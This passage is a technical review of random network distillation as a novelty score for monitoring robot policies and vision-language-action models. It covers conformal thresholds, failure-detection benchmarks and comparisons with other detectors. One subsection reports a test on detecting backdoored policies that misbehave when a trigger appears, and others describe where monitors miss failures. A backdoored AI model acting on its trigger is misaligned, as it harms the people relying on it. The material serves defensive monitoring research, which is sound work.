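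The method named in the paper's title also estimates ensemble variance with one extra network, which learns to predict the kernel similarity between pairs of inputs. For a new input, the method uses this network to estimate how much the training data reduce the uncertainty, then subtracts that from the initial uncertainty. Training the network on altered images as well raised the AUROC from 0.966 to 0.982. SVD-RND also improves by training on altered images, but it teaches the predictor to treat them as unfamiliar.

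Zanger, Van der Vaart and colleagues chose the learning rates using FashionMNIST as the familiar dataset and the other datasets as unfamiliar ones, so the absolute values may be somewhat optimistic for all the methods. *What classifiers know what they don’t?* (2021), a benchmark that includes RND, criticizes tests based on handcrafted alterations as too simple to show much about uncertainty in the real world.

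### How the old scores compare with current detectors

Other methods can now separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN almost perfectly, a pair on which ordinary RND failed badly. *Catalyst*, which rescales a detector's scores using statistics from inside an image classifier, reaches AUROCs of 0.985 to 0.992 with a nearest-neighbor detector. The method in *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) trains without labels, as RND does, and still reaches a best AUROC of 0.999 in tests with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN.

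A stricter measure is the share of house-number images that a detector misses when it accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* describes one of the methods in the table, which scores an image by its distance to an example that the classifier would label differently.

| Detector | House numbers missed |
|---|---|
| RND | 99.2% |
| SVD-RND, blur tuned on house numbers | 3.1% |
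| SVD-RND, blur set by effective rank | 5.6% to 5.9% |
| Counterfactual distance | 5.7% |
| Nearest neighbors with *Catalyst* | 4.5% to 9.3% |

SVD-RND performs surprisingly well for an older method that doesn't use class labels. But the networks and training differ between papers, so gaps of a few percentage points are weak evidence that one method is better than another. Choi and Chung also designed SVD-RND to address this kind of failure.

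A good result on SVHN, a collection of house-number photos, is no longer strong evidence that a detector works well in general. In *RankOOD*, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar collection, a method called CIDER has an AUROC of 0.972 on SVHN but only 0.676 on CIFAR-10. Even a basic detector that uses the classifier's highest class probability does better on CIFAR-10, with 0.785. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar collection and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar one, *VOLTA* reports AUROCs of 0.802 for its own method, 0.842 for dropout and 0.861 for a hyperbolic method.

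Choi and Chung did not test CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. Both datasets consist of small photographs of everyday things, so blurred copies might help much less with this pair. It would be useful to train RND on each dataset in turn, use held-out photographs from that dataset as the familiar images, and report both AUROCs.

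## Monitoring robot policies with the score

Image benchmarks measure how well a detector recognizes pictures from a different collection. Recognizing unfamiliar scenes is not enough to predict when a robot is about to fail, because robots often cope with scenes that are new to them. Römer and colleagues tested RND as one half of a failure predictor called FIPER, which raises an alarm only when the robot's observations look unfamiliar and its planned actions look uncertain at the same time.

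### From camera image to alarm

The policies in these tests learned by imitating demonstrations. They take one or two camera images and readings of the robot's own position, then plan a chunk of 8 or 16 future actions. The robot carries out the first four or eight of these and plans again. At each planning step, the RND half of FIPER does the following:

1. The policy's own encoder, now frozen, turns the observation into an embedding of 64 to 512 numbers, depending on the task.
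2. A frozen random target with four layers and a predictor with six layers both receive the embedding. The predictor has learned to copy the target on 10 or 50 successful runs.
3. The score is the distance between the two outputs, which is the square root of the summed squared differences.
4. FIPER adds up the scores from the last w planning steps and compares the sum with a threshold.

Taking the square root before adding makes isolated spikes count for less. Three steps with distances of 1, 1 and 1 add up to 3, while distances of 0, 0 and 2.5 add up to 2.5. With squared distances, the sums would be 3 and 6.25, so the single spike would score higher. Unsquared distances suit the purpose of the window, because a policy usually recovers from one odd observation but may not recover from several in a row.

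With a window length of w = 1, FIPER raised many more false alarms and gained little speed. Adding up all scores since the start of the run gives longer runs higher sums even when nothing unusual happens. If every step scores 1, a run of 75 steps ends with a higher sum than a run of 47. Failed runs tend to be longer, so the sum can help detect failures, but mostly after the robot has wasted a lot of time.

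The predictor trains only on successful runs, so "unfamiliar" means unlike those runs. A run can start in an ordinary scene and still get a high score later, for example when a block slides somewhere it never goes in a successful run.

### Uncertainty in the planned actions

The policies are generative, so they can return a different plan each time they receive the same observation. FIPER samples between 30 and 256 plans per step. For each future moment in the plan, it divides the space around the robot's gripper into cells and computes the entropy

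−Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of sampled positions in a cell. The sum over all moments in the plan is the action-chunk entropy.

Entropy works better than variance when a task has several good solutions. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, and half of its plans put the gripper 10 cm to the left and half 10 cm to the right. The standard deviation is 10 cm, but the plans occupy only two cells, so the entropy is 1 bit. If the plans are instead spread evenly over 16 cells between those two points, the policy is more uncertain about where to go. The entropy rises to 4 bits, but the standard deviation falls to about 6 cm.

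The entropy also reflects aleatoric uncertainty. If the people who demonstrated the task moved erratically, plans vary even in successful runs. The threshold then has to be high, so the monitor may miss failures.

### Setting the threshold

FIPER calibrates both signals by conformal prediction on successful runs. The simplest version uses one constant threshold, chosen from the highest windowed scores in each of M successful runs, as in the earlier ten-run example. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below δ, it sorts these maxima and takes the one at position (M + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. With 50 runs and δ = 0.1, the position is 45.9, so the threshold is the 46th smallest maximum. The maximum from a new successful run can fall at any of 51 ranks, and only the top five are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm at any point in the run is at most 5/51, or 9.8%.

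The bound holds only under the conditions of the calibration runs, so changing the lamp, moving the camera or retraining the policy can invalidate it. It also applies to the combined alarm, because requiring a second signal can only remove alarms.

A constant threshold ignores the fact that scores usually start low and change during a run. Römer and colleagues therefore also tried two thresholds that vary over time:

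- The *conformal band* computes the average score at each time step from some of the calibration runs, then uses the others to find how far a successful run strays from that average. The construction comes from Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini (2021), in *The Importance of Being a Band*, and it also bounds false alarms over the whole run.
- The *stepwise threshold* treats each time step separately, for example by taking the 90th percentile of the calibration scores at that step. It has no such bound. If a run had ten independent steps, it would stay below all ten thresholds only 35% of the time. Neighboring scores are correlated, so the real figure is better than that, but nobody can say in advance by how much.

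Both variants run out of calibration data late in a run because successful runs are usually shorter. By default, the *FIPER* code (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) repeats the last available threshold, so it then compares a slow run with scores from an earlier stage of the task.

### Results on five tasks

In the three simulated tasks, a robot sorts two blocks into boxes by color, stacks blocks (the test requires only one block in the target area) or pushes a T-shaped object into position. In the real tasks, an arm folds a rope into a pretzel and a mobile robot pushes a chair under a table. Römer and colleagues used 50 successful runs per simulated task and 10 per real task for training RND and for calibration. In the altered test runs, they changed, for example, the size of the blocks, the shape of the T or the starting position of the rope.

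The table gives balanced accuracy, for which 0.5 is chance.

| Task | Test runs, familiar / altered | RND alone | Action entropy alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 100 / 300 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Stacking | 200 / 600 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Pushing a T | 150 / 150 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Folding a rope (real) | 0 / 20 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Pushing a chair (real) | 0 / 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
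| Average | | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

The four other detectors in the comparison averaged between 0.61 and 0.69, so the combination of RND and action entropy did best overall. But adding RND to action entropy raised accuracy by at most 0.01 in the three simulated tasks, which have 1,500 test runs in total. Nearly all of the average gain comes from the two real tasks, and four fifths of it comes from the chair task alone. On that task, adding RND cut the share of successful runs with a false alarm from 40% to 7%, a difference of about four runs out of about 13.

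RND alone gave the earliest correct alarms, after 18% of the maximum run length on average, compared with 25% for action entropy and 30% for the two combined. It flagged 89% of failures but also 55% of successful runs, while the combination flagged 92% of failures and 35% of successful runs. In the rope task, the combined alarm came after about 23 of the 70 allowed steps, compared with about nine for action entropy alone. Waiting for an RND alarm as well therefore improved accuracy in that task but lost much of the warning time.

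The choice of threshold changes these results considerably. For the combined monitor, the averages are:

| Threshold | Bounds false alarms? | Failures flagged | Successes flagged | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Yes | 59% | 13% | 0.45 |
| Conformal band | Yes | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |
| Stepwise | No | 92% | 35% | 0.30 |

The headline figures come from the stepwise threshold, so the conformal bound does not apply to them. In ordinary use, if a robot failed in 5 of 100 runs, a monitor with these rates would raise about 5 correct alarms and 33 false ones. The false-alarm rate should be lower under familiar conditions, since most of the test runs had altered conditions. Römer and colleagues say the accuracy may be too low for uses such as an assembly line.

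FIPER also chose the window lengths and the type of threshold by timestep-wise accuracy over all the tasks, which requires failed runs, even though training and calibration need none. Every method had the same advantage, but the combined monitor had two windows to adjust and the others had one.

### Embeddings, images and actions as inputs

Römer and colleagues report that RND did significantly better on the policy's embeddings than on raw images, but they give no figures.

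They report figures for a version of RND that scores the planned actions, which they adapted from an earlier method. Its accuracy averaged 0.62, compared with 0.67 for RND on embeddings. RND on actions flagged only 43% of failures and 20% of successes, while RND on embeddings flagged most failures but also most successes. The difference of 0.05 in accuracy is no larger than the variation between random seeds, so it is weak evidence that embeddings are the better input.

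### Novelty without failure, and failure without novelty

The success rates in the simulated tasks let us calculate how well a perfect novelty detector would predict failures. In the sorting task, the policy succeeded in 89% of familiar runs and 57% of altered ones. A detector that flagged every altered run and no familiar one would catch 129 of the 140 failures but also flag 171 of the 260 successes, for a balanced accuracy of 0.63. The same calculation gives 0.59 for stacking and 0.56 for pushing the T.

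RND alone reached 0.59, 0.70 and 0.55 on these tasks. In sorting and pushing the T, it did not predict failure very well, scoring about the same as a perfect novelty detector would. In stacking it did clearly better, so its score there must reflect something about how the run is going, not only whether someone changed the scene. Results on the real tasks suggest the same. Every test run was altered, so a perfect novelty detector would flag all of them and score 0.5, well below RND's 0.72 and 0.80.

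On average, failures under familiar conditions got higher RND scores than successes under altered ones, as Römer and colleagues wanted. But individual scores overlapped a lot, as the 55% false-alarm rate shows.

Some failures are hard to detect from any single observation. The policy that pushes the T sometimes gets stuck with the T partly over the target but turned the wrong way. Successful runs may well pass through similar positions, so each image can look familiar even though the robot is making no progress. RND scores each observation separately, and if those scores are low, their sum over a window is low too. In the rope task, the experimenters sometimes rotated the rope about its own axis, which changes how it bends. This change isn't visible in the first image, and the problem appears only after the robot has put one end down and the rope springs back.

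Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) later isolated the two errors in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*. They first ran the T task in an unchanged scene, using a policy that succeeded only 20% of the time. RND flagged 15% of the failures and 14% of the successes, which is no better than chance. Its correct alarms all came at the very start of the run, so it was reacting to the starting position and not to anything the robot did. They then placed new objects, such as fruit or a pan, in the background of a real robot's task, and RND flagged about 60% of the runs that still succeeded.

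FIPER also requires high action entropy, which is meant to prevent the second kind of error. With stepwise thresholds, an alarm triggered by either signal flagged 95% of successful runs, while one that required both flagged 35%. But requiring both means that a low value of either signal can block a correct alarm. If a policy confidently does the wrong thing in an unfamiliar scene, its action entropy is low, so FIPER raises no alarm however high the RND score is.

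### What ten or fifty runs can support

With ten calibration runs, no choice of δ can improve on the earlier bound of 1 in 11. Römer and colleagues averaged their results over target rates from 10% down to 1%. For a constant threshold, ten runs support only the 10% target, and fifty runs support every target except 1%. The conformal band needs even more data because it splits the runs into two groups. Splitting ten runs evenly gives a best possible bound of 1 in 6.

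The bound is also an average over possible sets of calibration runs, and a user has only one set. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) derives how much the result varies. If the threshold is the m-th smallest of N maxima, the share of future successful runs that stay below it follows a Beta(m, N − m + 1) distribution. For a target of 10%, this gives:

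| Calibration runs | Average false-alarm rate | Standard deviation | Chance that the true rate exceeds 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 8.3 points | 11% |
| 50 | 9.8% | 4.1 points | 2% |
| 1,000 | 10.0% | 0.9 points | Practically zero |

The spread shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of runs, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also shows, so halving it takes about four times as many runs. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests that 1,000 calibration points are enough for most purposes, but here each point is a whole successful run, so that many are hard to collect on a real robot. Ten runs from a single afternoon may be even less informative than the table suggests, because they share the same lighting and work surface.

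All of this assumes that RND has not trained on the calibration runs. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that the bound strictly requires separate training and calibration sets, but they used the same runs for both and report that this worked well. Memorization is a serious risk with so little data. Ten chair runs of about eight planning steps each provide roughly 80 observations, while the predictor has more than 20 million weights. If it memorizes those observations, the calibration scores will be too low, which makes the threshold too low as well.

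The results for the T suggest that this happened. RND alone used the constant threshold, with target false-alarm rates of 10% or less, but flagged 69% of the successful runs. About 60 of those runs were in familiar conditions and 44 in altered ones. Even if RND flagged all 44, it must also have flagged about 28 of the 60 familiar runs, or nearly half. Römer and colleagues attribute the excess false alarms to the altered scenes, which the bound does not cover, but those scenes cannot account for all of the excess. They also suspect that separate and larger calibration sets would help. The later T experiment supports this. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues trained RND on the policy's demonstrations, calibrated it on 20 other runs and got a false-alarm rate of 14%. However, the policies also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of calibration.

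In the chair task, RND alone had an average accuracy of 0.80 over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.14. The results for action entropy did not vary at all, so the variation in RND's accuracy must come from its networks and their training.

The test results are the only evidence of how often the monitor misses failures, and the evidence from real robots is limited. The combined monitor caught all ten failures in the rope task, but a monitor that misses a quarter of failures would still catch all ten about 6% of the time. The real-robot tasks also included no familiar test runs, so they cannot show whether the false-alarm bound holds on a physical robot.

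## Comparisons with other detectors used to monitor agents

FIPER pairs RND with a second detector, while several papers from 2026 compare RND alone with other detectors, usually as a baseline for a new monitor. These papers test the detectors on vision-language-action (VLA) models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. RND ranks anywhere from first to last in these tests, depending heavily on what it receives as input and whether its training data included the task.

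### What the other detectors compute

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an embedding h lies from the average training embedding μ, relative to how much the training embeddings vary in that direction:

d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training embeddings. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, compute this from the features just before a policy's last layer. They do so separately for each future action in the plan and use the largest result.

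In the earlier two-feature example, the training inputs were (1, 0) and (2, 0), and RND gave the distant input (100, 0) a score of zero. That input's squared Mahalanobis distance is 98.5²/0.25, or about 38,800. But if the training embeddings form two separate groups, the Mahalanobis distance gives low scores to inputs in the empty space between them, because that space is close to the average.

Measuring the distance to cluster centers avoids that problem. The detector keeps only the directions in which the training embeddings vary most, sorts the embeddings into clusters, and scores a new embedding by its distance to the nearest center. But it discards any feature that was constant in training, so in the two-feature example it would give (1, 0.1) the same score as (1, 0).

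A learned density model estimates how common an embedding is. In the version called logpZO, a network learns to transform random noise into training embeddings. At run time, it maps a new embedding back to noise, and the embedding counts as unfamiliar if the result is unusually large. The method comes from *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, a 2025 paper by Xu, Nguyen and colleagues. According to Seligmann and colleagues, a density model of this type was the best of the several kinds of detectors compared in that paper.

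Other detectors measure disagreement among the policy's planned actions. They sample several plans for the same observation and compute the variance or entropy, or they check whether consecutive plans agree where they overlap. Seligmann and colleagues use a version of the second approach that takes little compute because it needs only the plans the robot has already made.

Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, measure sensitivity to small changes in the policy's weights. They add a random matrix

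ΔW = (σ/√d) A Bᵀ

to selected weight matrices. A and B contain random numbers, d is the layer's input size and σ sets the strength of the change. Four altered copies and the original policy then plan actions from the same starting noise, and the variance among the five plans is the score. If the training data determine what to do, small changes to the weights should barely affect the plan.

Classifiers learn from recorded failures. SAFE (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network on the policy's embeddings from successful and failed runs. One version scores each time step separately and adds up the scores, while another uses a recurrent network. Both label every step with the outcome of the whole run, so ordinary actions before a failure also count as failures. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a classifier so that the highest score in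 a failed run exceeds the highest score in a successful one.

In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) fit a linear function that estimates the share of the task remaining from the policy's activations. If successful runs take 100 steps on average, about 20% of the task should remain at step 80. If the estimate is 60%, the score is the difference, 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. A high score could reveal a robot stuck in a familiar-looking position, which RND tends to miss.

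| Detector | Data for building it | Main computation |
|---|---|---|
| RND | Familiar runs | Training a predictor |
| Mahalanobis distance | Familiar runs | Computing a mean and a covariance |
| Distance to cluster centers | Familiar runs | Dimension reduction and clustering |
| Learned density | Familiar runs | Training a density network |
| Disagreement among sampled actions | Little or none | Sampling several plans at every step |
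| Weight perturbation | Failed and successful runs to choose σ | Two to five policy passes at every step |
| Failure classifier | Failed and successful runs | Training a small classifier |
| Progress probe | Successful runs | Fitting a linear function |

All of them also need successful runs to set a threshold.

RND adds little delay at run time. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured 0.25 milliseconds per step for RND, compared with 0.03 for their probe, 0.12 to 0.18 for SAFE and 550 for a separate vision-language model that judges progress. The VLA policies in Seligmann and colleagues' tests take 77 to 136 milliseconds to plan their actions, so RND's delay is small by comparison. Sampling 32 plans per step was too slow for real-time use. Preparing RND took 153 minutes, compared with 70 for the Mahalanobis distance on the same graphics card. The density model took 183 minutes. Most of the 70 minutes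 went into extracting the features, which all three detectors need.

### Three novelty scores on the same features

Seligmann and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison, because they gave RND, the density model and the Mahalanobis distance the same features from the same policies. They tested two VLA policies, X-VLA and π0.5, on six real tasks, with about 80 runs per policy and task. They report the area under the precision-recall curve (higher is better) and how much of a failed run passes before an alarm at each level of precision (lower is better). The second measure treats a missed failure as an alarm at the end of the run.

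| Measure and policy | RND | Learned density | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision-recall area, X-VLA | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Precision-recall area, π0.5 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Detection time, X-VLA | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Detection time, π0.5 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The three are practically tied. (The two policies' precision-recall areas aren't comparable, since even random scores get an area about equal to the failure rate.)

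The detectors' ranking changes from task to task. With π0.5, RND scored 0.77 and the density model 0.61 on a task with a kitchen mixer, but RND scored 0.71 and the density model 0.88 on a task with blocks. Some of these reversals are probably due to chance, because Seligmann and colleagues ran RND with only one random seed on five of the six tasks. On the sixth, three seeds gave RND a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.88 with π0.5.

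The comparison is mostly fair to RND. But RND used the settings that Römer and colleagues had published, with only the input size changed, so tuning might have improved its results. RND also averaged its scores over the planned actions, while the Mahalanobis detector used the maximum.

The choice of features affected the results much more than the choice of detector. These policies start from random noise each time they plan, so their features vary even when the observation stays the same. Seligmann and colleagues remove this variation by using the same noise every time they extract features. Without this step, RND's area under the precision-recall curve for π0.5 fell from 0.73 to 0.49, while the largest gap between the three detectors' averages was 0.04.

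Checking whether consecutive plans agree worked better than any of the three novelty scores. Its average area under the precision-recall curve was 0.945 for X-VLA and 0.827 for π0.5. Seligmann and colleagues tuned two of the check's settings on one of the six tasks, but this is unlikely to explain all of its 0.10 lead over RND for π0.5.

### Twelve simulated changes and one real cup

Lee and Har tested five detectors with π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that changes the scenes of simulated manipulation tasks. Its four groups of tasks emphasize spatial relationships, objects, goals and long sequences. They ran each group with the objects moved, with the surroundings altered and with the objects' appearance changed, which gave 12 test sets of 500 runs each.

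The table shows the AUROC averaged over the three changes in each group. The last column counts the test sets in which the detector, at its calibrated threshold, flagged at least 40% of failures and accepted at least 40% of successes.

| Detector | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average | Usable threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster centers | 0.868 | 0.446 | 0.662 | 0.523 | 0.625 | 2 of 12 |
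| RND | 0.903 | 0.598 | 0.808 | 0.634 | 0.736 | 4 of 12 |
| Variance of sampled actions | 0.871 | 0.736 | 0.813 | 0.835 | 0.814 | 10 of 12 |
| Entropy of sampled actions | 0.856 | 0.685 | 0.914 | 0.915 | 0.843 | 7 of 12 |
| Weight perturbation | 0.910 | 0.800 | 0.886 | 0.867 | 0.866 | 12 of 12 |

RND ranked fourth of the five detectors. It had the highest AUROC on only one of the 12 test sets, the spatial tasks with altered objects. The policy succeeded in 97.8% of those runs, so that result is based on only 11 failures.

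RND's results depended much more on the group of tasks than on the kind of change. Its average AUROC was 0.72 for moved objects, 0.77 for altered surroundings and 0.72 for changed objects, but it ranged from 0.60 to 0.90 across the four task groups. The cluster detector did best and worst on the same groups as RND. Both detectors received the same embedding, the policy's final-layer features averaged over the planned actions. This suggests that RND's weaker results on the object and long tasks come at least partly from the embedding.

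The real-robot test had the opposite result. A robot arm had learned to put a green cup in a box, and Lee and Har replaced the cup with a black one. RND had the highest AUROC at 0.948, followed by weight perturbation at 0.862, cluster distance at 0.822, action variance at 0.803 and action entropy at 0.716. Every test run used the black cup, so RND must have separated failures from successes by some difference other than the cup's color, such as where the robot or the cup ended up.

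Lee and Har suggest that novelty predicts failure better when there is only one task. This is plausible, because the predictor then has a much narrower range of normal behavior to learn. It learned from 20 successful runs of a single task, compared with five runs for each of ten tasks in the simulation. But the test had only 20 failures and 30 successes. The AUROCs of RND and weight perturbation have standard errors of about 0.04 and 0.06 by a standard approximation, so RND's lead of 0.086 could be chance.

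All the detectors used the same calibration runs, constant threshold rule and average over five planning steps. RND was trained on runs separate from those used for calibration, which avoids the problem in FIPER's original tests. Lee and Har report no tuning of RND, but they used runs with known outcomes to choose how strongly their own method changes the weights. On the real robot, a strength of 0.1 gave an AUROC of 0.750 in the tuning runs, while 0.3 gave 0.400. The best strength in simulation was 0.6, so it did not carry over to the robot. Weight perturbation therefore needs some recorded failures in practice, although the score needs no training.

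On the real robot, RND's correct alarms came after 60% of the run, later than those of the four other detectors. In Römer and colleagues' tests, its alarms had been the earliest, probably in part because its thresholds there were low enough to flag more than half of successful runs.

### Tasks missing from the training data

A VLA policy can attempt tasks for which the monitor has no recordings. If every run of a new task looks unfamiliar, a threshold from the old tasks may flag all of them. This alone does not lower the AUROC, because failures may still score higher than successes within each task, but pooling several new tasks can lower it. Suppose successes score 2 and failures 4 in one new task, while successes score 7 and failures 9 in a less familiar one. Each task has an AUROC of 1, but the pooled AUROC is 0.75 because failures in the first task score lower than successes in the second.

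Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this with π0.5 on six simulated tasks, using 300 successful and 300 failed runs. They first trained the detectors on all six tasks, then on three tasks at a time, holding out the other three.

| Detector | Input | AUROC, all tasks | AUROC, held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RND | Images | 0.874 | 0.661 |
| Learned density | Image features | 0.881 | 0.667 |
| Learned density | Policy activations | 0.904 | 0.634 |
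| Action entropy | Sampled actions | 0.793 | 0.843 |
| SAFE, separate steps | Policy activations | 0.930 | 0.896 |
| SAFE, recurrent | Policy activations | 0.923 | 0.859 |
| Progress probe | Policy activations | 0.909 | 0.900 |

RND ranked seventh of 12 detectors on all tasks and sixth of eight on held-out ones. Performance fell by more than 0.2 for all three novelty scores, but only slightly for the classifiers and the probe. RND and the density model on image features were nearly tied, as in Seligmann and colleagues' tests. The comparison is limited because RND received visual observations, while the probe and SAFE received the policy's activations. SAFE also had 300 additional failed runs for training and calibration. The probe matched SAFE on held-out tasks without using any failures, so recorded failures aren't always necessary for good results on new tasks.

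Results were less clear on a real robot, where the researchers measured how well scores separated the moments after a failure from other moments. Averaged over held-out tasks, the probe had an AUROC of 0.81, the density model on activations 0.69, and RND 0.61. The two SAFE classifiers had 0.60 and 0.51, so their large advantage over RND in simulation disappeared. Each task had only ten failed runs, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

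Park and colleagues compared more detectors, but they changed RND in a way that makes their results hard to apply to ordinary RND. They trained one RND model on successful runs and another on failed runs, then subtracted the second model's score from the first's. An embedding typical of success might score 1 − 3 = −2, and one typical of failure 3 − 1 = 2. An embedding unlike either group might score 5 − 5 = 0, so an input that ordinary RND would flag gets a middling score.

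The table gives balanced accuracy averaged over five set-ups. Three are simulated, with the policies OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, and two use a real robot.

| Detector | Tasks in training | Tasks not in training |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster centers | 0.567 | 0.520 |
| RND | 0.611 | 0.548 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.648 | 0.654 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.711 | 0.614 |
| Learned density | 0.731 | 0.679 |
| SAFE, separate steps | 0.851 | 0.778 |
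| Park and colleagues' classifier | 0.905 | 0.865 |

The first five detectors all use the difference between a success score and a failure score. They received the same embeddings, so they can be compared with one another. RND ranked third or lower among them in every set-up, which conflicts with the near-tie in Seligmann and colleagues' tests. The subtraction may hurt RND in particular, because each of its two models has its own random target and the errors from both draws add up, whereas the Mahalanobis distance involves no random draw.

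The classifiers' accuracy also comes with a delay. On new tasks with OpenVLA, the version of SAFE that scores each step separately raised its correct alarms an average of 27% of a run's length after the failure began. Its scores accumulate over time, which makes late alarms more likely.

### Three versions of RND in one backdoor test

*TMT* (2026) applies the same kinds of detectors to a security problem. An attacker has tampered with a VLA policy so that it behaves normally until a trigger appears, and the monitor has to distinguish triggered runs from ordinary ones. The comparison includes three versions of RND: one that receives the robot's state, the RND half of FIPER, and one from ReDiffuser, a planning method that uses RND to estimate its confidence.

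The researchers fitted the detectors on ordinary runs of either three tasks or all tasks. When they used three tasks, they tested the detectors on other tasks. The table gives a separate AUROC for each attack because the attacks had different effects.

| Version of RND | Fitted on | Task disrupted | Goal changed | Gripper opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot state | Other tasks | 0.448 | 0.189 | 0.592 |
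| Robot state | All tasks | 0.995 | 0.972 | 0.907 |
| FIPER's RND half | Other tasks | 0.000 | 0.297 | 0.955 |
| FIPER's RND half | All tasks | 0.894 | 0.976 | 0.996 |
| ReDiffuser's RND | Other tasks | 1.000 | 0.626 | 0.716 |
| ReDiffuser's RND | All tasks | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.976 |

When trained on data from all tasks, every version of random network distillation (RND) did well. On new tasks, one version separated the disrupted runs from the ordinary ones perfectly, while another gave every disrupted run a lower score than every ordinary run. Because versions can differ this much, a result for "RND" means little without a description of the detector's input and training data.

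The version that used the robot's state ranked seventh, tenth and seventh of 11 detectors on new tasks. At its threshold, it flagged 37% of ordinary runs in the test with changed goals but only 0.6% of triggered ones. A robot's state does not show which object the robot is reaching for, so a run toward the wrong goal can look normal, but a harmless new task may require unfamiliar movements. The paper's own detector also had an advantage because it chooses which layer to monitor after it has confirmed a triggered run.

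### Do the reversals follow the kind of failure?

None of these studies sorts individual failures by type and gives RND's accuracy for each, so the evidence is indirect. The best support comes from comparing RND with the check on consecutive plans. Seligmann and colleagues observed that this check works well when the robot makes fast, jerky movements, as in their block and kitchen tasks. Their Mahalanobis score tends to do better when the robot keeps retrying the same action or falls back on a default movement. RND's results with π0.5 partly fit this pattern:

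| Task | RND | Agreement of consecutive plans |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Kitchen | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Drawer | 0.78 | 0.62 |

With X-VLA, the two detectors tied on the kitchen task and almost tied on the drawer task. The type of failure may therefore matter, but the policies fail in different ways even on the same task.

RND's performance may also depend on how visible a failure is. On Bhardwaj and colleagues' real robot, with all tasks in training, RND had an AUROC of 0.82 for putting a knife in a bowl and 0.52 for pouring coffee beans, perhaps because a few spilled beans change only a small part of the image. The density model on policy activations detected the coffee failures better, with an AUROC of 0.74. The progress probe had an AUROC of only 0.26 on that task, possibly because a robot can spill beans while its estimated progress looks normal.

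The kind of failure does not explain other reversals. In the backdoor tests, RND on the robot's state had an AUROC of 0.189 for changed goals in simulation. On a real robot, with the same type of attack and also on new tasks, its AUROC was 1. It flagged every triggered run and no ordinary one, and tied for the best result. The policy, robot and tasks all differed between the two tests, and the four pick-and-place tasks on the real robot may have resembled one another more than the simulated ones did.

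### Evidence relevant to language-model agents

All five studies are about monitoring robots. None tests RND on the activations of a text-based agent or on the agent's record of commands and tool calls. The coin-flip layer described earlier estimates novelty from a language model's representations, but it guides a search through reasoning steps rather than monitoring an agent.

OpenVLA offers a partial comparison because it generates robot actions one token at a time, as a language model does with text. Park and colleagues averaged its activations across layers and trained their detectors on the averages. In the simulated tasks, the RND version with separate success and failure models had a balanced accuracy of 0.526 on tasks in training and 0.509 on new ones, both close to chance. Scores based on the probabilities of the generated tokens did no better, at 0.49 to 0.53. SAFE reached 0.823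 and 0.775 with the same activations, so the activations contained information about failure that RND did not detect.

For text-based agents, the results on held-out tasks are probably more relevant than those on familiar ones, because users constantly make new requests. A useful test would train RND on activations from ordinary sessions, omitting whole types of tasks, and check whether harmful or failed sessions score higher than harmless sessions of the omitted types. The Mahalanobis distance on the same activations would be a good baseline, since it matched RND in the cleanest robot comparison and takes less time to prepare.
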